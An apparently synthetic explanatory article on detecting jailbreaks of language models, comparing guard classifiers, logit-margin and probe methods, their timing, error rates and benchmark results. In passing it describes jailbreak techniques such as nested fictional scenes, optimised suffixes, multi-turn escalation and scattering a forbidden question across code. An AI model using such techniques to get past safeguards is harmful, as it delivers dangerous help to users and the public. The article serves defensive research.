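# Detecting jailbreaks of language models during generation and after it

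## What a jailbreak is and when a detector can act

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one as a public assistant train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give that help anyway. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a fictional scene, others add a string of characters that a search program has found to weaken refusals, and still others approach the request over several harmless-looking turns. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble the question.

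Refusal training does not stop every jailbreak prompt, so operators add detectors, which raise an alarm or cut the answer off. A detector can classify an exchange before the model answers, during the answer or after it. Classifying early can keep harmful text from the user, but the detector has little evidence to use until more of the answer is written, and the user may have read the whole answer by the time it is complete. Much of the research on jailbreak detection is about how much accuracy detectors lose by classifying early and how much harm they allow by classifying late.

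### How a model writes an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of roughly a dozen to a hundred layers. Each layer recalculates every token's vector, taking into account the tokens before it. The vectors each layer produces are the model's hidden states.

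From the last layer's hidden state at the newest token, the model calculates a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary held only "Sure", "I" and "The", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software either picks a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 600-token answer takes 600 such rounds, and each round produces new hidden states and logits.

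To avoid repeating earlier work in every round, the software stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed in the KV cache and calculates only what the newest token adds. Without caching, a guard classifier, which is a second language model that labels text safe or unsafe, would need much more computation because it would have to start again from the prompt at every check. Cunningham and colleagues found that caching made it practical to check an answer in small batches of tokens as the model produced them. A probe needs even less computation because it is a small classifier that takes as input the hidden states the protected model has already calculated.

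### Attempts and successes

A jailbreak attempt is a prompt or conversation built to get forbidden content out of a model. It succeeds only if the model then gives the harmful help. Attempts can far outnumber successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and obtained just over 62,000 policy violations, roughly one for every 29 attempts. A perfect detector of attempts would have raised about 1.8 million alarms, more than 1.7 million of them for attempts that failed.

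A detector that reads only the prompt also flags attacks that the model refuses, because the prompt is the same whatever the model does next. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) gave GPT-5 only the user's side of 91 conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attempts, and 78.0% once its instructions included a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques. Neither figure measures how many of the attacks worked, since GPT-5 did not have the replies. Detecting attempts may be enough for an operator who wants to know which accounts are probing the system, but one who wants to stop harmful answers needs evidence about the answer.

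Harmful prompts can get harmless answers, and the reverse also happens. To train a detector, Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference*, assembled about 29,000 prompt–answer pairs, including 6,091 harmless answers to harmful prompts and 160 harmful answers to harmless prompts. These proportions reflect how they built the set and don't show how common such pairs are in real traffic, but a detector of harmful answers that relied on the prompt alone would tend to misclassify both groups.

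Success is also a matter of degree. According to *AlcaTRAz* (2026), judging it requires considering the intent behind the prompt and how far the answer fulfils that intent, from refusal through partial help to full compliance, and researchers have no agreed standard for where to draw the line. Papers also define "jailbreak" differently. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses the word only for prompt templates that work. It combines a template with ten harmful requests and counts the template as a jailbreak if the responses contain at least five different categories of harm. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard classifiers that apply the "jailbreak" label only to prompts. They grade answers for harm and separately mark whether each one is a refusal. Two papers on "jailbreak detection" may therefore measure different tasks, and their scores are comparable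 only if the tasks match.

### When the verdict comes and what it rests on

Detection methods differ in what they read and when they run, though they are often presented as a single choice between reading logits in real time and classifying text afterwards. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) sorts existing detectors by their input, which may be the prompt, the model's output or its internal signals. The type of input does not determine when a detector runs, because logits, hidden states and text are all available before, during and after the answer.

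A detector can act before the model generates any text, because the logits for the first token are available at the end of the prompt. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) flags a prompt if the probability of the most likely first token is below a threshold. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures the compliance–refusal margin before the first token, over the first five tokens, and over the whole answer. This margin is the average logit of words such as "Sure" minus the average logit of words such as "Sorry".

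A text classifier can examine the prompt alone, each sentence of the answer as it appears, as *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes, or the complete answer, as one version of Qwen3Guard does. Classifiers that read hidden states can act at the same three stages. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) applies a lightweight classifier to the hidden states of the prompt, while Cunningham and colleagues run a probe throughout the answer. They contrast it with earlier probes by McKenzie and colleagues (2025), which combine all token scores into one verdict on a finished text.

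| Evidence | Before the answer | During the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | First-token probability (*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*) | Margin over the first five tokens (Park and colleagues) | Margin over the whole answer (Park and colleagues) |
| Hidden states | Classifier on the prompt's hidden states (*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*) | Running probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | One pooled probe verdict (McKenzie and colleagues) |
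| Text | User's turns only (*Guarding the Guardrails*) | Sentence-by-sentence check (Yu and colleagues) | Whole-answer classifier (Qwen Team) |

The logits in this table are those of the protected model. A guard classifier is also a language model with its own logits, and *SelfGrader* (2026) computes its score from the guard's logits for a few chosen tokens instead of from the guard's written verdict. A detector that takes text as input can therefore still compute its score from logits.

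The choice of evidence often depends on access to the model. Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states. Computing the margin requires the full set of logits, or at least the scores of the chosen words, and Park and colleagues found that a list of the 20 most likely tokens was too short. A company that buys answers from another firm's model usually has little besides the text.

### One answer of 600 tokens

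Suppose a user hides a request for a forbidden procedure inside a story, and the model complies. It writes 600 tokens at 50 tokens per second, so the answer takes 12 seconds. The first sentence is a friendly introduction of 20 tokens. The first detail that would help someone do harm comes at token 90. The right-hand column below assumes that the service displays each token as soon as the model generates it.

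| Moment | Verdict that becomes possible | What the user has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | Any verdict on the prompt, from its text, its hidden states or the first-token logits | Nothing |
| Token 5 (0.1 s) | Compliance–refusal margin over five tokens | A few words of agreement |
| Token 16 (0.3 s) | Probe score averaged over a 16-token window | Most of the preamble |
| Token 20 (0.4 s) | First check by a sentence-level classifier | The preamble |
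| Token 90 (1.8 s) | First verdict from a detector that waits for explicit harm | The first harmful detail |
| Token 108 (2.2 s) | Verdict after 18% of the answer | That detail and 18 more tokens |
| Token 600 (12 s) | Verdict from a whole-answer classifier | Everything |

Two of these rows use numbers from real systems. Sixteen tokens is the window over which Cunningham and colleagues averaged scores when they trained their probe. In use, they replace the window with a running average, which can give a score sooner. The 18% is the average share of an answer that Li and colleagues' detector needed.

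Placing the harm at token 90 may favor the slower detectors, because unsafe content can begin earlier. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked where the unsafe content begins. In 91% of those answers, it began in the first sentence.

What the user sees also depends on how the service delivers the text. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, the service holds back each chunk of text until the check is complete. In the other, it sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once a check finds a problem. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a similar choice for the company's guardrail software and warns that, with streaming on, violating content may appear briefly before a guardrail triggers.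 Kavumba and colleagues call this interval the exposure window.

If the system holds back the entire answer, the user can't read any of it before the detector acts, but in this example has to wait 12 seconds in front of an empty screen. Yu and colleagues' design holds back one sentence at a time and checks it while the model writes the next. Their check took 36 milliseconds on average, and a model running at 50 tokens per second needs 200 milliseconds to write a ten-token sentence, so the user would barely notice the delay. If the check caught the sentence containing token 90, the user would never see that sentence.

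### Thresholds, counts and error rates

Most detectors produce a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The following invented counts show how a detector for harmful answers classifies 1,000 exchanges at one threshold.

| Exchange | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt, model gives the harmful help | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Jailbreak attempt, model refuses | 30 | 120 | 150 |
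| Ordinary request, harmless answer | 8 | 792 | 800 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. If the task were to detect jailbreak attempts, the same flags would give a recall of 37.5% (75 of 200) and a false-positive rate of 1% (8 of 800).

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which a harmful answer reaches the user. Without a detector, the ASR is 50 of 200, or 25%. A detector that blocks every flagged answer before the user reads it lowers the ASR to 5 of 200, or 2.5%. If the detector flags answers only after the user has read them, the ASR stays at 25%, however high the recall.

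Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Li and colleagues also let the operator set how many suspicious tokens must accumulate before the system stops the answer. A higher number means fewer false alarms but more misses.

ROC-AUC describes a detector across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Many papers on guard classifiers instead report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends partly on how rare harmful cases are.

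### What a detector gains by waiting

The basic difficulty with early detection, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that two answers can share a harmless opening and then diverge, one into harmful instructions and the other into something innocent. A detector must therefore either flag the opening based on a guess about what follows or wait until the harm has begun.

In at least one comparison, a detector that judges an answer during generation did moderately worse than one that waits for the whole answer. Across six benchmarks, Kavumba and colleagues list an average F1 of 83.6 for the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard and 80.4 for the streaming version of the same size. The two versions are also built differently, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

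A detector can catch most unsafe answers within the first few sentences. On a test set that Yu and colleagues built themselves, their detector had flagged 54.6% of unsafe answers by the end of the first sentence, 89.8% by the second and 99.8% by the sixth. But every check of a safe answer is another chance of a false alarm. Averaged over five benchmarks, the detector flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point.

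Waiting longer does not always help. Park and colleagues used the compliance–refusal margin to separate successful from failed attempts in a set of 720. The ROC-AUC was 0.680 before the first token, 0.771 over the first five tokens and 0.758 over the whole answer. The last two values are too close to rank, so for this signal, waiting beyond the fifth token added little or no benefit.

The later a detector acts, the more harmful text the model can generate. On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, Yu and colleagues' detector first flagged answers as unsafe after 4.7% of their length on average. Stopping there avoided about 450 tokens per answer. At 50 tokens per second, that is nine seconds of harmful text that the model would have generated if the detector had checked only the finished answer.

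## Classifiers that read the finished answer

A classifier that waits for the whole answer can't stop the model from generating harmful text, but it can judge the text in full. Because it runs only once per answer, the provider can use a larger and slower classifier. Most detectors of this kind are guard classifiers.

### From a policy to a verdict

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard classifier with 3 billion parameters. Its input starts with a fixed message that explains the task, followed by three fields. The first is an instruction that sets the context and the level of strictness. The second states the policy as a yes/no question, such as "Does this response promote physical violence?" The third is the text to classify, which can be a prompt, an answer or both.

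The guard processes this input once and calculates logits for the next token, as any language model does. The software keeps only the logits for "yes" and "no" and applies the softmax function to the pair:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the score s is 0.82. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so it flags the answer as a policy violation. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is 1.5 here. A threshold of 0.5 flags every answer for which "yes" has the higher logit. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would require a gap of at least 2.2, so this answer would pass. An operator can therefore balance recall against false alarms by changing the threshold, without retraining the guard.

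A guard could do well in training by answering "yes" to any unpleasant text, whatever the question. To prevent this, Shieldstral's training data pairs the same harmful text with a question that fits it, labelled "yes", and with a question about a neighbouring category, labelled "no".

Other guards give their verdict in words. Qwen3Guard's whole-answer version names a category of harm and rates severity as safe, unsafe or "controversial", a label for cases where reasonable policies differ. The Qwen Team trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and applied this label where the models' verdicts conflicted. An operator can count controversial answers as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), which works like a threshold with two settings. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 detection systems, found that the 8-billion-parameter version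 caught 95.8% of harmful answers in strict mode and 88.8% in loose mode.

Some guards don't let the operator change the policy. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, tested several guards against its own list of 13 harm categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard received the policy in its prompt, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 received the list in a slot reserved for it, but Qwen3Guard kept its built-in policy. A guard with a fixed policy can score lower in such a test because it defines harm differently, even if it applies its own definition well.

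### Fine-tuned guards, prompted models and rubrics

All the guards described so far were fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples. The alternative is to ask a general model to judge the text, which needs no training data, but the result depends on the wording of the prompt. Waibl and colleagues told each general model to output only 1 if a text was harmful and 0 if it was benign. In a trial on 1,400 prompts, GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% correctly with this short instruction and 86.1% with a longer, policy-style one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% to 84.5% with the longer one. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tests safety judges in Chinese, cites earlier work in which a new prompt for the same judge changed the measured rate of harmful answers.

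Rubric grading replaces the single question with several narrower ones. A grader might record whether the answer refuses, whether it addresses the request and how usable its instructions are, and then combine the marks. This suits answers that comply only in part, and it gives human reviewers reasons they can check. *Who Judges the Judges?* describes one such system, JAILJUDGE, as an explainable framework for judging whether a jailbreak succeeded.

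Writing out reasoning takes time, and it may not make a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict more accurate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that outputs only a label with guards that write their reasoning first. On harmful answers, the label-only guard averaged 77.31, and two reasoning guards averaged 76.56 and 77.14. The reasoning guards were slightly ahead on three of the smaller test sets, so the comparison is close to a tie.

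Anthropic uses both prompted and fine-tuned Claude models as classifiers, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Several can run at once, each looking for a different kind of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens, so the company must limit both the compute they use and their false alarms.

### Specialised tools against general models

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised detection products with general models that were asked only for a 0 or a 1. Its benchmark, BELLS, covers only prompts, so it tests the judgement a guard needs, but not on finished answers.

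BELLS sorts prompts along two axes. One is harm: benign, borderline or harmful. The other is whether the prompt is direct or wrapped in a jailbreak. The researchers collected 990 direct prompts, 330 for each level of harm, and made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Some versions disguise the text, for example by encoding or reversing it, others set the request in a story, and a few come from a second model that rewrites the request until it works. The overall score gives half its weight to detection and half to avoiding false alarms:

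score = ¼ × (recall on jailbreak prompts) + ¼ × (recall on direct prompts) + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

| System | Recall, direct harmful prompts | Recall, harmful prompts in a jailbreak | False-positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large (general) | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
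| NeMo (specialised) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard (specialised) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The two recall headings in the paper's summary table seem to be swapped, because the "adversarial" figures match the rates the paper lists elsewhere for direct prompts. The table above switches them back.

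All six general models scored above all five specialised products, though Mistral Large led NeMo by far less than the margin of error. NeMo is a borderline case, since it is GPT-3.5, a general model, with an elaborate prompt. Among the other products, LLM Guard shows the weakness most clearly. It caught four in five harmful prompts in a jailbreak wrapper but almost no similar requests made plainly, which suggests that it had learned to recognise jailbreaks rather than harm. Its score of 0.700 looks better than it is, because a detector that never raises an alarm would score 0.5.

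The researchers called this a "bitter lesson", after the finding that general methods tend to overtake specialised ones as computing power grows. They also found that models did not reliably refuse requests they had classified as harmful. On more than half of the prompts, Mistral Large either answered a request it had classified as harmful or refused one it had classified as benign. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on about 30%.

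In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the benign prompts were too easy. The published samples include a question about what to do after a snake bite and one about whether the model likes going to the movies. Prompted models often mistakenly flag ordinary requests over far-fetched harms, and prompts this innocent would not reveal that problem. The commenter added that having a model check itself roughly doubles the computation a service needs. The researchers replied that a smaller model could check a larger one for about 10% more computation, but they had not tested this.

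BELLS-O, the successor to BELLS, includes finished answers, and general models lose their advantage on them. Waibl and colleagues used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers.

| System | Harmful answers caught | False-positive rate | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (general) | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict (guard) | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s |
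| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (guard) | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (guard) | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 s |
| ShieldGemma 2B (guard) | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 s |

The recall of the top five does not differ significantly between guards and general models. Qwen3Guard is about nine times as fast as GPT-5.2 and costs about 9 cents per 1,000 answers one at a time, or 1 cent in batches, compared with 95 cents for GPT-5.2. General models stayed ahead on jailbreak prompts. The median general model flagged 14.2% of harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper, while the median specialised detector flagged 50.4%.

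The objection about easy benign examples still applies, because BELLS-O leaves out borderline cases. False-positive rates near zero may reflect the test set more than the guards. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested one guard on six public benchmarks and measured false-positive rates from 0% on HarmBench to 27% on Aegis 2.0.

### The strongest guard models

Lenin and colleagues also compiled F1 scores for detecting harmful answers on those six benchmarks, taking the figures for other developers' guards from earlier reports. The table gives the average and the score on WildGuardTest, which includes many jailbreak attempts.

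| Guard | Year | Parameters | Average F1 | WildGuardTest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 (judges during generation) | 2026 | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 4 billion | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | 3 billion | 82.5 | 80.4 |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 7 billion | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 billion | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 2026 | 4 billion | 80.2 | 77.6 |
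| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 8 billion | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | 68.9 | 66.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 27 billion | 65.6 | 52.4 |

Among guards that wait for the whole answer, Qwen3Guard has the best average, and its 8-billion-parameter version scores the same as the smaller one. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 82.7 for an even smaller model, with 0.3 billion parameters, against 84.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in the same comparison. It also reports up to 16.6 times less delay than guards built on language models.

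The first Llama Guard appeared in 2023. The benchmark *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 training examples for that model, 10,500 for ShieldGemma and 86,759 for WildGuard. Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million and Shieldstral on about 54 million. Performance has not improved in proportion to the data, since WildGuard is still within about two points of the leaders. The Llama Guard models have fallen further behind. In a comparison in *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and 4 caught only 53.6% and 52.5% of harmful answers.

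WildGuardTest is the most relevant of these benchmarks to jailbreaks, and no guard in the table scores above 80.7 on it. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 30.1% of the harmful answers in it. Some apparent errors on public benchmarks come from wrong labels, but the much higher recall in BELLS-O is probably due in large part to how explicit its harmful answers are.

### What the rest of the answer adds

Some answers can be judged only from their whole text. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. An answer can also open with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway, or discuss the toxicity of pesticides for several paragraphs before explaining how to make one.

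Qwen3Guard's whole-answer version leads its streaming version by about three points, and the lead narrows only slightly in the smaller models, to 2.6 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.5 at 0.6 billion. This gap is not inevitable, because HaloGuard 2.0 matches the best whole-answer guards while judging during generation. However, its developers used errors on the same benchmarks to design extra training examples, which may have inflated its score.

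An answer can also reveal harm that the prompt leaves unclear. BELLS-O tests answer screening with harmful responses to the same prompts it uses to test prompt screening, apart from the hate-speech prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 64.6% of the harmful prompts and 92.1% of the harmful answers. The rate rose from 70.4% to 82.3% for Llama Guard 4 and from 89.5% to 95.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 92.5% to 91.3% for WildGuard. The answers came from a model without the usual safety training, and later paraphrasing removed many of their hedges, so they are easier to recognise than the half-compliant answers that a jailbreak may produce.

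A service that checks only once can also use a slower classifier. One check by GPT-5.2 adds about 1.12 seconds to a finished answer. Running the same check after each of 600 tokens, one after another, would take more than 11 minutes.

### Holding the answer back or withdrawing it

A service that classifies only complete answers must either hide each answer until it has been classified or show it immediately and remove it if the classifier labels it "unsafe".

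If the service holds the answer back, the user waits for the model to write all N tokens at v tokens per second and then for the check, which takes c seconds:

wait = N / v + c

For a 600-token answer, with the checking times from BELLS-O, this gives:

| Generation speed | Writing time | Wait with Qwen3Guard 8B | Wait with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens per second | 24 s | 24.1 s | 25.1 s |
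| 50 tokens per second | 12 s | 12.1 s | 13.1 s |
| 100 tokens per second | 6 s | 6.1 s | 7.1 s |

Without the hold, the first token would appear after 0.04 seconds or less, so nearly all of this is added waiting time. Most of the wait is the time the model takes to write the answer, so a faster classifier barely shortens it. Shorter answers reduce the wait, since 50 tokens take one second to write at 50 tokens per second. For software that can't use an answer until it is complete, the hold adds only the checking time.

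The hold delays every user, including the large majority who asked for nothing harmful. If all 1,000 exchanges in the earlier invented example had 600-token answers, users would wait a total of about 3 hours and 20 minutes so that the service could block 45 harmful answers.

Showing an answer immediately and withdrawing it if it is flagged avoids the wait but protects less. At 50 tokens per second, Qwen3Guard's verdict arrives 12.1 seconds after the answer starts. A person who reads four words per second has by then read about 50 of roughly 450 words, so withdrawal can keep someone who came across harmful text by accident from reading most of it. But someone who built a jailbreak to get the text can copy it or save it with a program as it arrives. False alarms are also more noticeable, because a harmless answer disappears while the user is reading it.

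### One extra token instead of a second model

A post-hoc check does not require a second model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Immunization*, reuse what the protected model has already calculated. Once the answer is complete, their method appends a special "gist" token, whose vector they trained to gather evidence of harm from the text before it. The model processes this one token, and a small classifier turns the token's hidden state at a middle layer into a verdict:

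p = C(E(t, g))

Here t is the prompt and answer, g is the gist token, E is the part of the model up to that middle layer and C is the classifier. Thanks to the KV cache, the model only has to process g. The researchers estimate that this takes about a thousandth of the generation time for a 2,000-token sequence. In their timing test, the average time per request rose from 7.18 to 7.21 seconds, or 0.4%. Self Defense, an earlier method that has a language model examine the answer, took 36.13 seconds.

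The labels in the training data depended on the answer, so harmful answers counted as jailbroken even when the question was harmless, and refusals counted as safe even when the question was harmful. The researchers then tested the detector on Llama 2 7B against an attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self Defense | 42.9% | 14.2% |
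| Classifier on the answer's last token | 77.4% | 0.7% |
| Classifier on the gist token | 98.9% | 0.6% |

Comparing the gist token with the answer's own last token shows what the gist token contributes. The model uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next token, so that state may hold little information about whether the answer as a whole is harmful.

The same detector did far worse on Llama 3 8B, where it caught only 18.2% of the jailbreaks. The researchers suspect that prompt length was the cause, because their training questions averaged 13 tokens, while the attack needed prompts averaging 3,061 tokens to get past this model. The full method keeps training the detector on the jailbreaks it catches, which raised recall to 40.0%. It also trains the protected model to refuse similar prompts. Even this weak detector supplied enough examples for the model to refuse all of them by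 the second half of the test.

The method reduces computation more than it reduces delay, because a service that holds the answer back still has to wait for the model to write it.

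## Detectors that read next-token scores

A model's next-token scores take almost no extra computation to use, and they contain information that the text lacks. If a model writes "Sure" when its probabilities were 60% for "Sure" and 35% for "Sorry", the scores show how close it came to refusing. Some detectors use this information to predict whether a jailbreak attempt will succeed, and others use it to judge the request itself.

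### The compliance–refusal margin

Temporal Logit Observability, a method from Park and colleagues, tracks the compliance–refusal margin at every token and needs no training. It relies on two fixed lists of English words and phrases. The refusal list has 26 entries, such as "I cannot", "Sorry" and "illegal", and the compliance list has 21, such as "Sure", "Here's" and "Step 1". At each step t, the software calculates the margin from the ten highest logits on each list:

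S_t = (mean compliance logit) − (mean refusal logit)

A positive margin means the model is leaning towards compliance. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same total, so a difference between two logits corresponds to a ratio between two probabilities. At a margin of 1.8, the geometric mean probability of the leading compliance tokens is about six times that of the leading refusal tokens.

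The crossing time is the first token at which the margin falls below zero:

t_cross = the smallest t ≥ 1 for which S_t < 0

The following invented numbers show two jailbreak attempts. Step 0 is the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and doesn't count towards the crossing time.

| Step | Attempt A: compliance | Attempt A: refusal | Attempt A: margin | Attempt B: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
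| 0 | 14.0 | 11.5 | +2.5 | +3.1 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 13.2 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 11.7 | +0.4 | +2.2 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 12.0 | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 12.5 | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 12.7 | −1.9 | +1.2 |

Attempt A crosses at token 3 and has an average margin of −0.62 over the first five tokens. Attempt B has not crossed by token 5 and has an average margin of +1.78 over the same tokens. The method would therefore rate attempt B as more likely to end in a harmful answer.

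The subtraction matters because the two averages mostly rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.979. On 11 of the 12 combinations of model and attack in the experiment described below, the whole-answer margin separated successful from failed attempts with a ROC-AUC of 0.787. Used alone, the refusal average scored 0.622 and the compliance average 0.518, which is close to chance.

The software splits each listed phrase into tokens and ignores their order, so "Step 1" adds "1" to the compliance list. The margin then also rises when "1" becomes likely for an unrelated reason.

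### How well the margin predicts success

Park and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and attacked each in three ways. GCG adds a string of characters optimised to make a compliant opening more likely. DeepInception is a template that sets the request inside nested fictional scenes. The multi-turn attack uses three turns to make the topic seem normal and asks for the harmful content in the fourth. They made 720 attempts, with 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 combinations of model and attack. Llama Guard 3 classified 285 of the attempts (39.6%) as successful.

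The crossing time separated successful from failed attempts with a ROC-AUC of 0.784, or 0.734 and 0.804 with labels from two other judges. The margin can cross zero at any point in the answer, so the crossing time is not purely an early signal. In one successful attack on Mistral, the margin first fell below zero at token 42. A detector that must decide by token 5 can use the average margin up to that point, which did almost as well. A logistic regression, a simple trained classifier, reached 0.826 using 13 features of the margin's path over the answer.

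A baseline that looked only for refusal keywords scored 0.748 (95% confidence interval 0.715 to 0.780). This interval overlaps with the one for the crossing time, 0.750 to 0.816, so the logits may add little to what a keyword search finds.

These figures pool all 720 attempts, which can make a score look better than it is. DeepInception succeeded in 80% of attempts on Mistral, while the multi-turn attack succeeded in 5% on Llama. A score can do well on the pooled data partly by separating such groups, even if it can't predict which attempts within a group will succeed. The next table gives the results for each combination of attack and model, and the effect of a stop rule based on the crossing time.

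| Attack | Model | ROC-AUC, crossing time | ROC-AUC, keywords | ASR without rule | ASR with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Llama | 0.799 | 0.825 | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| DeepInception | Mistral | 0.667 | 0.625 | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepInception | Qwen | 0.653 | 0.723 | 58.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepInception | Gemma | 0.792 | 0.832 | 38.3% | 0.0% |
| GCG | Llama | 0.987 | 0.855 | 8.3% | 1.7% |
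| GCG | Mistral | 0.705 | 0.693 | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| GCG | Qwen | 0.519 | 0.540 | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| GCG | Gemma | 0.629 | 0.725 | 33.3% | 11.7% |
| Multi-turn | Llama | 0.614 | 0.649 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Multi-turn | Mistral | 0.570 | 0.947 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Multi-turn | Qwen | 0.685 | 0.500 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Multi-turn | Gemma | 0.528 | 0.510 | 18.3% | 18.3% |

Keywords averaged 0.702 over the 12 combinations, slightly better than the crossing time at 0.679. That lead depends on the multi-turn attack on Mistral, which succeeded only three times. Without it, keywords average 0.680 and the crossing time 0.689, so the data don't show that either is better. Both were close to guessing for GCG on Qwen.

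Using the average margin over the whole answer instead of the first five tokens improved detection somewhat when results were averaged by combination, from 0.717 to 0.750. In the pooled data, the two did about equally well. Classifiers trained on hidden states from the first five tokens averaged 0.803 across the four models, against 0.694 for the margin over the same tokens.

### Stopping answers that show no sign of refusal

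The stop rule in the table allows an answer to continue only if the margin falls below zero at least once in the first five tokens. Otherwise the system stops the answer and shows a standard refusal. Over all 720 attempts, the rule cut the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%.

The effect depended heavily on the attack. The ASR fell from 57.9% to 3.3% for DeepInception and from 43.8% to 18.8% for GCG, but it stayed at 17.1% for the multi-turn attack. The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks on the four models. In each of them, the margin must have dipped below zero within five tokens before the model gave the harmful help, and one such dip is enough to get past the rule.

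A large drop in the ASR also doesn't show that the rule can tell successful attacks from failed ones. The rule stopped 41 of the 46 successful GCG attacks on Qwen, but crossing time barely separated the two groups, so it must have stopped many failed attempts too. Stopping a refusal does little harm, but a rule that stops answers so readily may also stop harmless ones.

Park and colleagues surprisingly report no false alarms on plain harmless queries. A model has no reason to refuse an ordinary question, so one might expect its margin to stay positive and trigger the rule. In the appendix, they attribute the 0.0% to "a separate check" but give neither a sample size nor an explanation.

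One possible explanation is that the margin often turns negative for reasons unrelated to refusal. For harmless requests in the GCG format, the average margin over the answer was −0.53 on Llama, −0.52 on Mistral and −0.60 on Qwen. The researchers attribute such patterns mainly to the format of the prompt. If plain questions have the same effect, ordinary answers would cross zero early and pass. A crossing would then not be reliable evidence that the model is close to refusing, and the zero false-positive rate might not hold for other kinds of harmless question.

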